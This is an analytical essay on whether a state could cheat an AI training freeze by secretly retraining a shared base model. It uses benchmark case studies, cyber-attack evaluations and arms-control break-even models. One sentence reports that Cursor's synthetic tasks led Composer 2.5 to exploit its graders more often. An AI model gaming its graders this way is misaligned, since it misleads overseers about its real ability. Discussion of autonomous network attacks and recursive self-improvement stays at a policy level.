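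Intelligence archives are far larger but harder to grade. A report records what an analyst believed, and the truth may never have come out. A model trained to agree with old reports would learn the analysts' mistakes along with their skill. Questions with known answers, such as whether a government fell within a year, avoid this problem, but rivals could write many of the same questions from newspapers.

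A copy of a classified computer network would be a realistic training environment in which success is easy to test. But most governments run similar commercial operating systems and equipment, so a rival could train a model in many of the same skills on its own networks. Unlike the results of old weapons tests, the copy would also become less accurate over time as the real network receives software updates and new equipment.

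Some of this material is useful without any training. A model can search an archive and read the relevant documents to answer a question, and no proposed rule forbids this. The MIRI draft also leaves post-training below 10²² FLOP unregulated. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, that is enough compute for supervised training on about 45 billion tokens, or tens of billions of words. A state could therefore make considerable use of its records lawfully. Cheating would mainly add large RL runs, in which the model practises using the records.

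### When general models overtake specialists

OpenAI measured how long one specialised model stayed ahead. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it compared three systems on two tests. The first test simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers. The second was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students in which about 360 points out of 600 earned a gold medal.

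OpenAI made the specialised model o1-ioi by continuing the RL training of its general reasoning model, o1, on difficult programming problems. o1-ioi also used a selection procedure that people had designed for the contest. For each part of a problem, the model wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The general model o3, which OpenAI tested a few months later, had no such procedure. OpenAI submitted the 50 answers, out of about 1,000, for which o3 had used the most computing.

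| System | Codeforces rating | Score at the 2024 IOI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not given |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | not given |
| o1-ioi with its selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

Specialised training accounted for only 134 of the 541 points by which o1-ioi beat o1 on Codeforces. The rest came from filtering and selecting answers, which anyone with access to a model could do. At the olympiad, o1-ioi's 10,000 programs included enough good ones to score 362 points, just above the gold threshold, but its selection procedure missed many of them. o3 learned during training to check its own work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing the results with those of its fast one.

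Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, later reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights OpenAI has published. Their method also generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from each group in turn. Under a freeze, other states could lawfully use this method to counter a rival's secret training in competitive programming.

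Computer security may offer a more important example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model and attributes its cyber capabilities to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. If so, a state might gain more in this field by training a model broadly on programming than by training it on secret records of intrusions.

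Anthropic has not published the model's training data, and a company has reasons not to describe its product as a purpose-built hacking tool. Gary Marcus, a scientist quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model is "tuned to particular things" and points out that it was no better at biology than its predecessor. The system card, Anthropic's technical description of the model, reports large gains on many tests, which fits a general improvement better than narrow tuning. The two views differ little in practice, because heavy training on programming is itself a kind of specialisation that helps with finding flaws in code.

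The lead may also have been short. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios he expected competitors to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. Epoch AI notes that some observers already consider GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model available by mid-May, equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, is the closest commercial parallel to a state with unusual data and a shared base model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, into a specialised programming model.

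Cursor first continued the model's original training, next-token prediction, on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used RL on tasks that imitated its customers' work as closely as possible, with the same tools the finished model would use. To test the model, it built CursorBench from its own engineers' programming sessions. These tasks are vaguer and larger than those in public tests. The median request is 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten lines in two widely used public tests.

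| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs) | Terminal-Bench (command-line work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | not tested | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Specialised training helped Composer 2 most on tasks like those it was trained on. It gained 25 points over Kimi on CursorBench, the test that most resembled its training, although this is Cursor's own test and may favour its model. On Terminal-Bench the gain was 11 to 14 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual it was nearly nine points when Cursor ran both models, but less than one point over the score Moonshot had reported for Kimi. A better setup for Kimi apparently raised its score on that test by almost as much as all of Cursor's training did.

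Retries would probably not have closed the gap on CursorBench, because both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during RL. In the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, by contrast, training reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all.

Cursor also used a lot of compute, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from its data. Lee Robinson, a vice president there, said that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the original training took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor added about 8.5 × 10²⁴. Cursor's addition would be 85 times the MIRI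 draft's ceiling for post-training and would take 1,000 H100s about eight months.

GPT-5.4, a general model, was already ahead of Composer 2 on all three tests when Cursor published its report. But Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, by 61.3 to 58.2, and cost much less to run. Cursor believes that Composer 2 is smaller than competing models of similar ability, so its specialised training may have made up for a smaller base model.

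Sixty days later, in May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5. It started from the same Kimi weights and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, gains of six and nearly eight points. On a newer version of CursorBench the gain was 11 points, according to Digital Applied (2026). handyai, in *Model Drop*, lists the scores of two general models next to it:

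| Model | CursorBench v3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest setting | 64.8 | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | 59.2 | 77.8 | 82.7 |

Cursor's training substantially improved an older open model and brought it close to the best general models in the field it was trained for, but the model fell well behind GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks that were less like Cursor's own. Cursor's use of synthetic tasks weakens the case that private data gives a lasting advantage, since a competitor without Cursor's customers could generate such tasks too. The synthetic tasks also led the model to exploit its graders more often, and Cursor had to monitor for this.

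Cursor then stopped building on the shared base. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor's next model is trained from scratch, with ten to twenty times as much compute as its predecessors, and should also handle tasks other than programming. The company presumably expected more from a larger model than from another round of training on Kimi. Under a freeze, neither Cursor nor its competitors would have had that choice.

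### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied what hostile users might achieve with them. For the study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Even then it performed worse than o3, a general closed-weight model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance.

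A model with dedicated training again did worse than a stronger general one, this time outside ordinary programming. The comparison with other open models is more relevant to a freeze on open models, and the specially trained model had only a small lead over those. But the rankings are weak evidence of how much the training itself added, because the other models differed from gpt-oss in many ways. The study also did not test what a government could do with its own data. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it was deciding whether to release the model.

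### What a freeze would change

These cases only partly support the argument that better base models overtake specialists and that a freeze would prevent this. OpenAI attributes o3's results to more RL and more compute, and does not credit a new base model. A rule that banned new base models but allowed post-training would therefore not have protected o1-ioi's lead. The MIRI draft would also ban large post-training runs, so developers who complied with it could not have turned o1 into o3. Composer fits the argument better, because it competed with models built on other, probably larger, bases.

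A rough calculation suggests how much the pace of general progress matters:

life of a specialised lead = size of the lead / monthly progress of lawful models in that field

Anthropic's general models rose from 48.4 on CursorBench with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, to 58.2 with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, a gain of three or four points a month. At this rate, the 25 points that Cursor added to Kimi would last six to eight months against a competitor that started from Kimi's level. If a freeze limited competitors to half a point a month, gained through better prompts and tools, the same lead would last more than four years, provided nobody discovered it. The half point is an assumption. Such gains would probably slow as users ran out of improvements, and the lead would then last even longer.

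How fast a specialised lead shrinks depends on the terms of the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, an approved new model might overtake a specialist built on an older one. Under Plan A's rising capability ceiling, the lead would shrink much as it does in today's market, though more slowly if the ceiling rose slowly.

A cheating state with enough computing power could also strengthen the frozen base model in its chosen field before starting RL, while other states had to keep to small training runs. Cursor's further training on code improved the results of later RL. In a smaller experiment with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Cursor gave three versions different amounts of this training and then the same RL. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards.

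Discovery also limits the advantage, because rivals may then be free to train general models and build their own tasks. If they needed a year to find substitutes for the cheater's data but only four months to copy a method, the advantage from data would last eight months longer. If they couldn't find a substitute and then restored the freeze, the advantage might last as long as the agreement did.

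### What rivals could use instead

The states most likely to compete with a cheater have secret data of their own. China, Russia and the United States all have weapons programmes, intelligence services and classified networks. Their records differ, so each might lead in a different speciality. A state that secretly trained the model on its missile tests would be ahead in judging similar missiles, but a rival could learn much of the same physics by training on its own tests. The advantage would be greatest over countries without comparable weapons programmes.

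Commercial developers have dealt with closed systems by imitating them. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents from its website, but a developer can train an agent on a replica of a shop because anyone can see what the original looks like. A rival that had never seen a classified network would have to guess at its layout, and no replica can supply missing measurements from a physical experiment. Synthetic tasks therefore substitute well for private programming data, fairly well for network data and poorly for physical test results.

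Evidence is mixed on how well skills carry over between fields. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other tasks do. Composer improved most on the work it had practised. Anthropic, however, says Mythos Preview's skill in security came from its skill in programming. Rivals can gain more from ordinary tasks in fields closer to programming, so a private collection of tasks for those fields loses its value sooner.

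When skills transfer little between fields, a lead in a remote field is safer, because progress elsewhere does not help rivals catch up, but it is also less widely useful. A model trained on data from weapons tests would probably be no better than its rivals at AI research or breaking into networks. Nearly all the evidence that specialised models lose their lead comes from programming and security, where developers of general models put the most effort into training and where training tasks are easiest to buy. A freeze on training could plausibly extend a lead in those fields from months to years while the lead stayed secret, but rivals would probably need only months to catch up once they were free to train. Data from physical tests might support a longer lead, if there is enough of it to train on.

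## What could a state do with the edge?

A model that scores higher on tests gives a state power only if it helps the state's hackers, analysts, weapons designers or AI researchers achieve more. Their results also depend on things a model can't supply, such as access to a rival's network, scarce materials or time for experiments. A modest improvement in the model may therefore be decisive in one kind of work and nearly useless in another.

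### Cyber operations

An attack on a computer network usually achieves little if it stops halfway, so a small gain in a model's ability can matter a great deal if it lets the model finish. One test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

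A later version of Mythos Preview completed the institute's first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With so few attempts, the later of two equally good versions would lead the earlier one by this much nearly one time in five. But the later version also completed the institute's second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

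If all 32 steps of the attack were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, raising a model's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks it completes, from 30% to 60%.

These results show that the practical effect of capability gains can come in steps, but they don't measure what post-training adds, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may also differ in size and original training. The two versions of Mythos Preview are a closer comparison, but AISI doesn't explain what Anthropic changed between them.

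In an open market, others soon cross the same threshold. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result in April. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models then exceeded that trend. A secret training run that doubled this length would therefore have equaled less than five months of ordinary progress. Under a freeze, the others might stay below the threshold for years.

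A state with plenty of lawful chips might still complete the attack with the weaker, permitted model by running it for longer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

Real targets are harder to attack than the one in the test. The simulated attack starts after the intruder has gained access to the network, no defenders respond, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe. That is weak evidence about what a government could do, though, because companies try to stop their customers from using public models for attacks.

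The largest states already employ people who can carry out a 20-hour attack, so they would mainly gain scale. If a model can finish the job unsupervised, the same staff can attack many networks at once. But each attack gives the victim a chance to find the flaw the attacker used, and the software's maker can then fix it for everyone. The other parties can also use the permitted model to search their own systems for flaws. A cyber edge would probably help most in a single large operation prepared in advance, for example at the start of a war, and less in steady peacetime spying.

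### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence services collect far more material than their staff can read, so even a modestly better model could help them choose what to look at. Suppose a service intercepts a million messages a day, of which 100 matter, and its analysts have time to read 1,000. The permitted model flags 80 of the important messages, along with about 10,000 unimportant ones (1% of the rest). Analysts who read 1,000 of the flagged messages at random find about eight important ones. If a retrained model flags 90 important messages and only about 5,000 unimportant ones, the same analysts find about 18.

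The gain in the example comes mainly from fewer false alarms. A rival could get some of that gain lawfully by having the permitted model check each flagged message again. But repeated checks won't help if the model always misreads a certain dialect or code word, and training on the service's own archive might correct those mistakes.

A better model could help a government that lacks the staff to read what it collects, but it would do little for one that lacks sources in the right place, because no model can find a message that was never intercepted. A better model also may not recognise false information that an opponent has planted. And political leaders may ignore a correct report, as Stalin did when he dismissed many warnings of the 1941 German invasion.

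### Weapons research

A weapons programme needs materials, factories, tests and experienced staff as well as a design, and a better model speeds up only some of the work. If it makes a share s of the programme f times as fast, then:

new duration = old duration × (1 − s + s / f)

If design and analysis take up 20% of a ten-year programme, a model that doubles the speed of that work saves one year, and an infinitely fast model would save two.

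The best experimental evidence that a model's knowledge may not lead to practical success comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biology safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

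The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. They helped less with assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and ingredients. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

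The trial can't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They estimate from the combined results of all the tasks that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed.

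A state would have newer models than those of mid-2025, and trained scientists who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Both are reasons to expect it to benefit more than the novices did. But the trial compared people who had models with people who had none. A cheating state's scientists would have only a somewhat better model than their rivals, which is a much smaller difference. If laboratory skill and equipment limit progress, a ten-point gain on a biology test may make no noticeable military difference.

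The gain could be larger where a state already has the materials and facilities and mostly needs better predictions. A model trained on missile test records might help engineers choose which designs to test and avoid some failed flights, though each flight would still take as long as before.

### AI research and compounding

A lead in AI research might grow by itself, because a better model could help its developers train the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when such feedback would keep progress accelerating without more researchers or chips. A hidden project would be in a similar position, because it would find it hard to add either.

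Their basic model follows two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency is high if developers need little training compute to reach a given level of ability, and capability is what the resulting AI can do. Better algorithms raise capability, and more capable AI helps researchers find still better algorithms. At the same time, past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if:

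effect of efficiency on new discoveries + (effect of capability on new discoveries × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

If the sum of the two terms is below 1, the growth rate falls over time as ideas become harder to find. The first term alone has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so whether growth slows depends on how much AI adds through the second.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional unit made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per unit has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI companies' engineers report. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the 9% has been rising, so they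 don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An invented example shows what these percentages would do to a hidden project. The 15% threshold implies that each unit makes the next about 15% harder to gain. Suppose the project gains three units in its first year, and its staff and chips stay the same afterwards:

| Increase in research productivity per unit | First three units | Next three | Three after that |
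|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 9% | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 15% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |

At 9%, the improved model makes research about 30% faster after the first year, but each round still takes longer than the one before.

Compounding also depends on how far training can take the model. Cunningham and colleagues note that if capability has a ceiling, algorithms could keep improving without making the AI any better. Khatri and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed model level off, so a project that only retrains a permitted base model may reach such a ceiling. It might then have to train its own larger model, which takes far more computing.

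### What scarce chips allow

A hidden project has to divide its chips between running the model and testing the model's ideas. If the model is the size of DeepSeek-R1 and the chips generate text at 10% of their peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could run about 27,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. That would be a large workforce for cyber operations or intelligence analysis. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cut the number of copies to about 2,700.

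In AI research, the number of chips available for experiments would soon limit the copies' progress. If the project used half of its chips to run the model, 13,500 copies would share the other 500 for experiments. In a year, those 500 chips could complete about 45 training runs the size of R1-Zero's. The project could learn more from smaller runs, but their results don't always hold at full scale. A project with 500,000 chips, the figure in the AI Futures Project's scenario, could complete more than 20,000 runs of R1-Zero's size a year, probably more than it had good tasks for.

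*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, is more optimistic about progress with a fixed stock of chips. It concludes that the first systems able to automate AI development completely might produce dramatically better ones within months. The two main obstacles it names are that only a limited number of experiments can run at once and that each new generation takes months to train, but it argues that more efficient algorithms could ease both. Training time matters less to a project that only retrains an existing model, since a run like R1-Zero's takes days. But the report is about AI that can do all of the research, and a modest post-training gain would not give that ability to a permitted model that falls well short of it.

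Isolation also puts the project at a disadvantage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a similar model to several organisations and finds that progress can compound across a field that shares its improvements, even when it could not compound within any single organisation. Under Plan A, research is public, so a hidden project could benefit from this shared progress. Under the MIRI draft, it would get little outside help, but its rivals would not be compounding their own gains either.

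For now, a secretly improved model would probably speed up its developers' work without starting a runaway cycle of AI improving AI. A state would have a better chance of starting one if the permitted model were much stronger and had been frozen when AI already did most AI research.

### Secrecy against use

The more a state uses its model, the more it gains and the more evidence it leaves. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read many German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. Germany could have ended this by changing its ciphers, so the Allies told few people and often arranged a cover story before they acted. For instance, when a decrypted message revealed a supply convoy's position in the Mediterranean, they might first send an aircraft over the ships so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. These precautions caused delays and some missed opportunities,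 but the Allies used the decrypts for years, and the British government kept the secret until the 1970s.

A state with a secret model could similarly credit its successes to clever prompting, more computing or a good analyst, since everybody would have the permitted base model. A small edge is easier to explain away than a large one, but it is also less useful.

The uses differ in how much they reveal. AI research can stay inside the project, but it benefits the state only when the state uses the improved model for something else. Intelligence analysis leaves no trace until a government acts on it. Weapons research shows up mainly in tests and construction, which foreign governments already watch. Cyber attacks leave victims with code and records to study, and a sudden run of sophisticated intrusions might lead them to suspect that the attacker has a better model than the permitted one. Selling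 the model's services abroad, or letting the state's companies use it, could bring large economic benefits, but rivals could then test it.

The risk of exposure also grows with the number of staff who know about the model. If each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing it each year, the annual chance of exposure is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. An intelligence service might keep the group small by giving analysts the model's conclusions without saying where they came from. The analysts would then be unable to question the model and would have less reason to trust the conclusions.

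### Would 100,000 hidden chips matter?

Whether any of this gives a state strategic power depends partly on what other states have. In the online discussion of Plan A, one commenter claims that a covert project with about 100,000 chips "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage in Plan A", but that it might if the world had instead dismantled its chips and the factories that make them. The commenter is apparently a member of the AI Futures Project, since they refer to a model of covert projects that "we have". They end by saying that the outcome isn't obvious either way.

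The comment describes a scenario set in 2040. Other countries are used to living without advanced computers, and negotiations over how to restart AI are making no progress. The covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient than in 2030. The project is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years later.

The ratio of chips supports the claim. In Plan A's scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents do lawful AI research, while the hidden project has 100,000. By Gan's rule that research capacity grows with the square root of the number of chips, the lawful research has about 32 times the hidden project's capacity. Even with algorithms a hundred times more efficient, the hidden project's chips would do the work of only ten million. If the others had kept only 10,000 chips in total, the hidden project would have about three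 times their research capacity.

Another participant in the discussion doubts that a project in the dismantled world could turn its research lead into power. Unless the secret AI could make weapons from almost nothing, it would need factories, robots and more chips, and other states would notice the construction and bomb it. Under Plan A, it could instead try to seize existing data centres and robots. The commenter also believes that chips mostly fail after about five years, so a project that began in 2030 would need hidden spares to be running in 2040. The commenter gives no evidence for either claim, but together the two arguments make the advantage in the dismantled world less certain than it appears from the ratio of chips.

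Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* expands on the worry about existing data centres. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast. On that estimate, a burst that would have taken a year could take two weeks by 2033 and less than a day by 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the authorities consider too dangerous to use, and a state that broke the deal could start using them almost at once.

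This argument mainly concerns a state that takes over large declared data centres, to which 100,000 hidden chips would add little computing power. But a hidden project could also use the banned algorithms without having to discover them, and could test them before the state took over the data centres. Large lawful computing capacity therefore protects the other states only while they can stop a cheating state from using its share.

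The comparison also measures general research, and an edge in one field would need far fewer chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about three days, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling for retraining an old model. If that pushed the model past a threshold in cyber operations, the millions of chips elsewhere would not by themselves undo the gain. Under Plan A, the lawful models might soon pass the same threshold, because their developers would still be training them. Under the MIRI draft, the other states could run the permitted model on their chips to search for flaws in their own networks, but they could not lawfully retrain it on the same scale. A hidden project too small to matter under Plan A could therefore matter under the MIRI draft, even if the other states kept most of their chips.

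## When would the edge justify the risk of being caught?

Before secretly retraining a model, a government has to weigh what it expects to gain against what it would lose if the others found out. Arms-control theorists have studied this comparison since about 1960, and they put at least as much weight on what happens after detection as on the chance of detection.

### What follows detection

The risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains, as Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, developed the argument in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé separated measures that restore the military situation from measures that punish. Iklé used the phrase "heads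 you lose, tails we're even" for the attitude of a violator who expects only the restoring kind, since it keeps its gain if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does.

If a state secretly retrained its model under an AI freeze, the obvious response would be for the other parties to retrain theirs, but that would only restore the balance. Responding quickly would shorten the cheater's advantage without punishing it further, so a penalty would have to come from something else, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

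In 1988, the US Senate was considering a treaty to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. He did not promise that inspectors would find every missile, but *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports his claim that the Soviet Union could keep a significant hidden force only at great cost and risk.

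This test depended heavily on what counted as "significant". A study from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, connects the earlier American standard to a doctrine that small changes in the balance between huge arsenals, such as a few extra missiles among thousands, did not matter. A small improvement in a model could matter more if it lets the model complete attacks it previously failed to finish.

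Cryptographers use a related idea. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid getting caught. A protocol against such an adversary doesn't have to make cheating impossible. It only has to give the honest parties a high enough chance of noticing, so that:

chance of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating

The designer of a cryptographic protocol can prove a minimum chance of detection, but treaty negotiators can only estimate that chance, and they also have to guess at the other two quantities.

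### A break-even calculation

Suppose the edge is worth v a month to the cheater and lasts D months. The project costs C whether or not it stays secret. The others have a chance q of eventually exposing it, and the cheater then pays a penalty L. Cheating pays if:

vD > C + qL

In an invented example, a month of the edge is worth 1, the project costs 2, the chance of exposure is 30% and the penalty is 40. The project cost plus the expected penalty is 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14, so the edge has to last more than 14 months to justify the risk. On average, the state would lose 10 with a four-month edge and gain 10 with a 24-month edge.

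Companies have usually matched each other's post-training advances within two to eight months. Rivals who noticed the retraining at once and were free to do their own could therefore keep the cheating state's edge well below the level that would justify the risk of being caught, but the state might stay ahead for years if they noticed nothing.

The assumption that the edge is worth the same amount each month fits intelligence analysis better than war. If the state wants the model for a single large cyber operation that would be worth 20, that operation alone justifies the project, even if the edge disappears the next day.

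### When exposure can come only while the edge lasts

Treating q as fixed hides a problem, because others have more time to notice a project that runs for longer. Suppose instead that exposure can happen only while the edge lasts, at a constant monthly rate h, and that it ends the edge immediately. The chance of exposure is then 1 − e^(−hD), and the edge lasts (1 − e^(−hD)) / h months on average. Putting these into the calculation gives:

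expected net gain = (v / h − L) × (1 − e^(−hD)) − C

Leaving the fixed cost aside, whether cheating is worthwhile does not depend on how long the edge lasts (D). It is worthwhile if v / h is greater than L, and not if it is smaller. A shorter edge gives the cheater less to gain but also gives the others less time to catch it, so the expected gain and the expected loss shrink in the same proportion.

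With a monthly value of 1 and a penalty of 40, the expected monthly penalty equals the monthly value at an exposure rate of 2.5% a month. The table includes the fixed cost of 2.

| Monthly exposure rate | Net gain from a 4-month edge | Net gain from a 24-month edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.4 | +10.8 |
| 2% | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| 3% | −2.8 | −5.4 |

At 2%, the four-month project loses money only because of its fixed cost. At 3%, a longer edge increases the loss because each extra month adds more risk than value.

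Quick matching therefore deters a cheater only if the project is expensive to set up or the secret can still come out after the edge is gone. Staff may talk years later, or a new government may open the files. Suppose a project that survives undetected has a 20% chance of being exposed later, and that exposure carries the same penalty. At the 2% rate, the 24-month project goes from a gain of 1.8 to a loss of 3.1. The four-month project, which could never have earned more than 4, loses 8.6.

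Slow responses help the cheater. If the others need three months to decide and four to match, the cheater can keep its edge for seven months after exposure. For the cheater, this is equivalent to cutting the penalty from 40 to 33, and it raises the dividing line from 2.5% to 3% a month.

### Gan's agreement game

In these examples the others monitor for free and always respond. Gan drops the first assumption and tests the second, in a game between two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Each can comply or secretly advance. In the main example, both countries have the same four payoffs:

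| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The country advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| The country waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Each country's payoff combines the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control (4, shared equally unless one side breaks out), the cost of developing or pausing, and the risk of an AI catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, where 0.2 is the cost of pausing.

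If somebody is cheating, monitoring produces m findings a month on average. It also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, discovering a violation takes 18 months on average.

If the cheating is discovered within the response window, the other country resumes development and the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. A 32% chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff for complying. The chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the monthly rate of discovery. At the highest rate the countries will pay for, this chance reaches 32% when the window is 6.89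 months. With a shorter window, adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

In the main example, the window is the time a follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. It starts at 12 months and shrinks as the world's computing power grows. At month 18.9 of the pause, it falls below the 6.89 months needed for cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. Doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If the other country needs two months to restart development, cooperation stops being possible earlier, at month 10.9.

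Even when the agreement works in this sense, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government might want more assurance. Holding that chance to 10% with a 12-month window would require monitoring that produces about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for in the example.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, but the results depend heavily on them. When Gan substitutes the risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable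 immediately, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement can last only a few days.

### Two countries with the same model

In the version of the game closest to a shared base model, both countries have equal capability and computing power, so a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead at all were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress. The last column applies Gan's formula with the cost of monitoring halved.

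| Lead needed to be decisive | Last month cooperation is possible | The same at half the monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | never | 10.9 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| 12 months | 12.4 | 26.2 |

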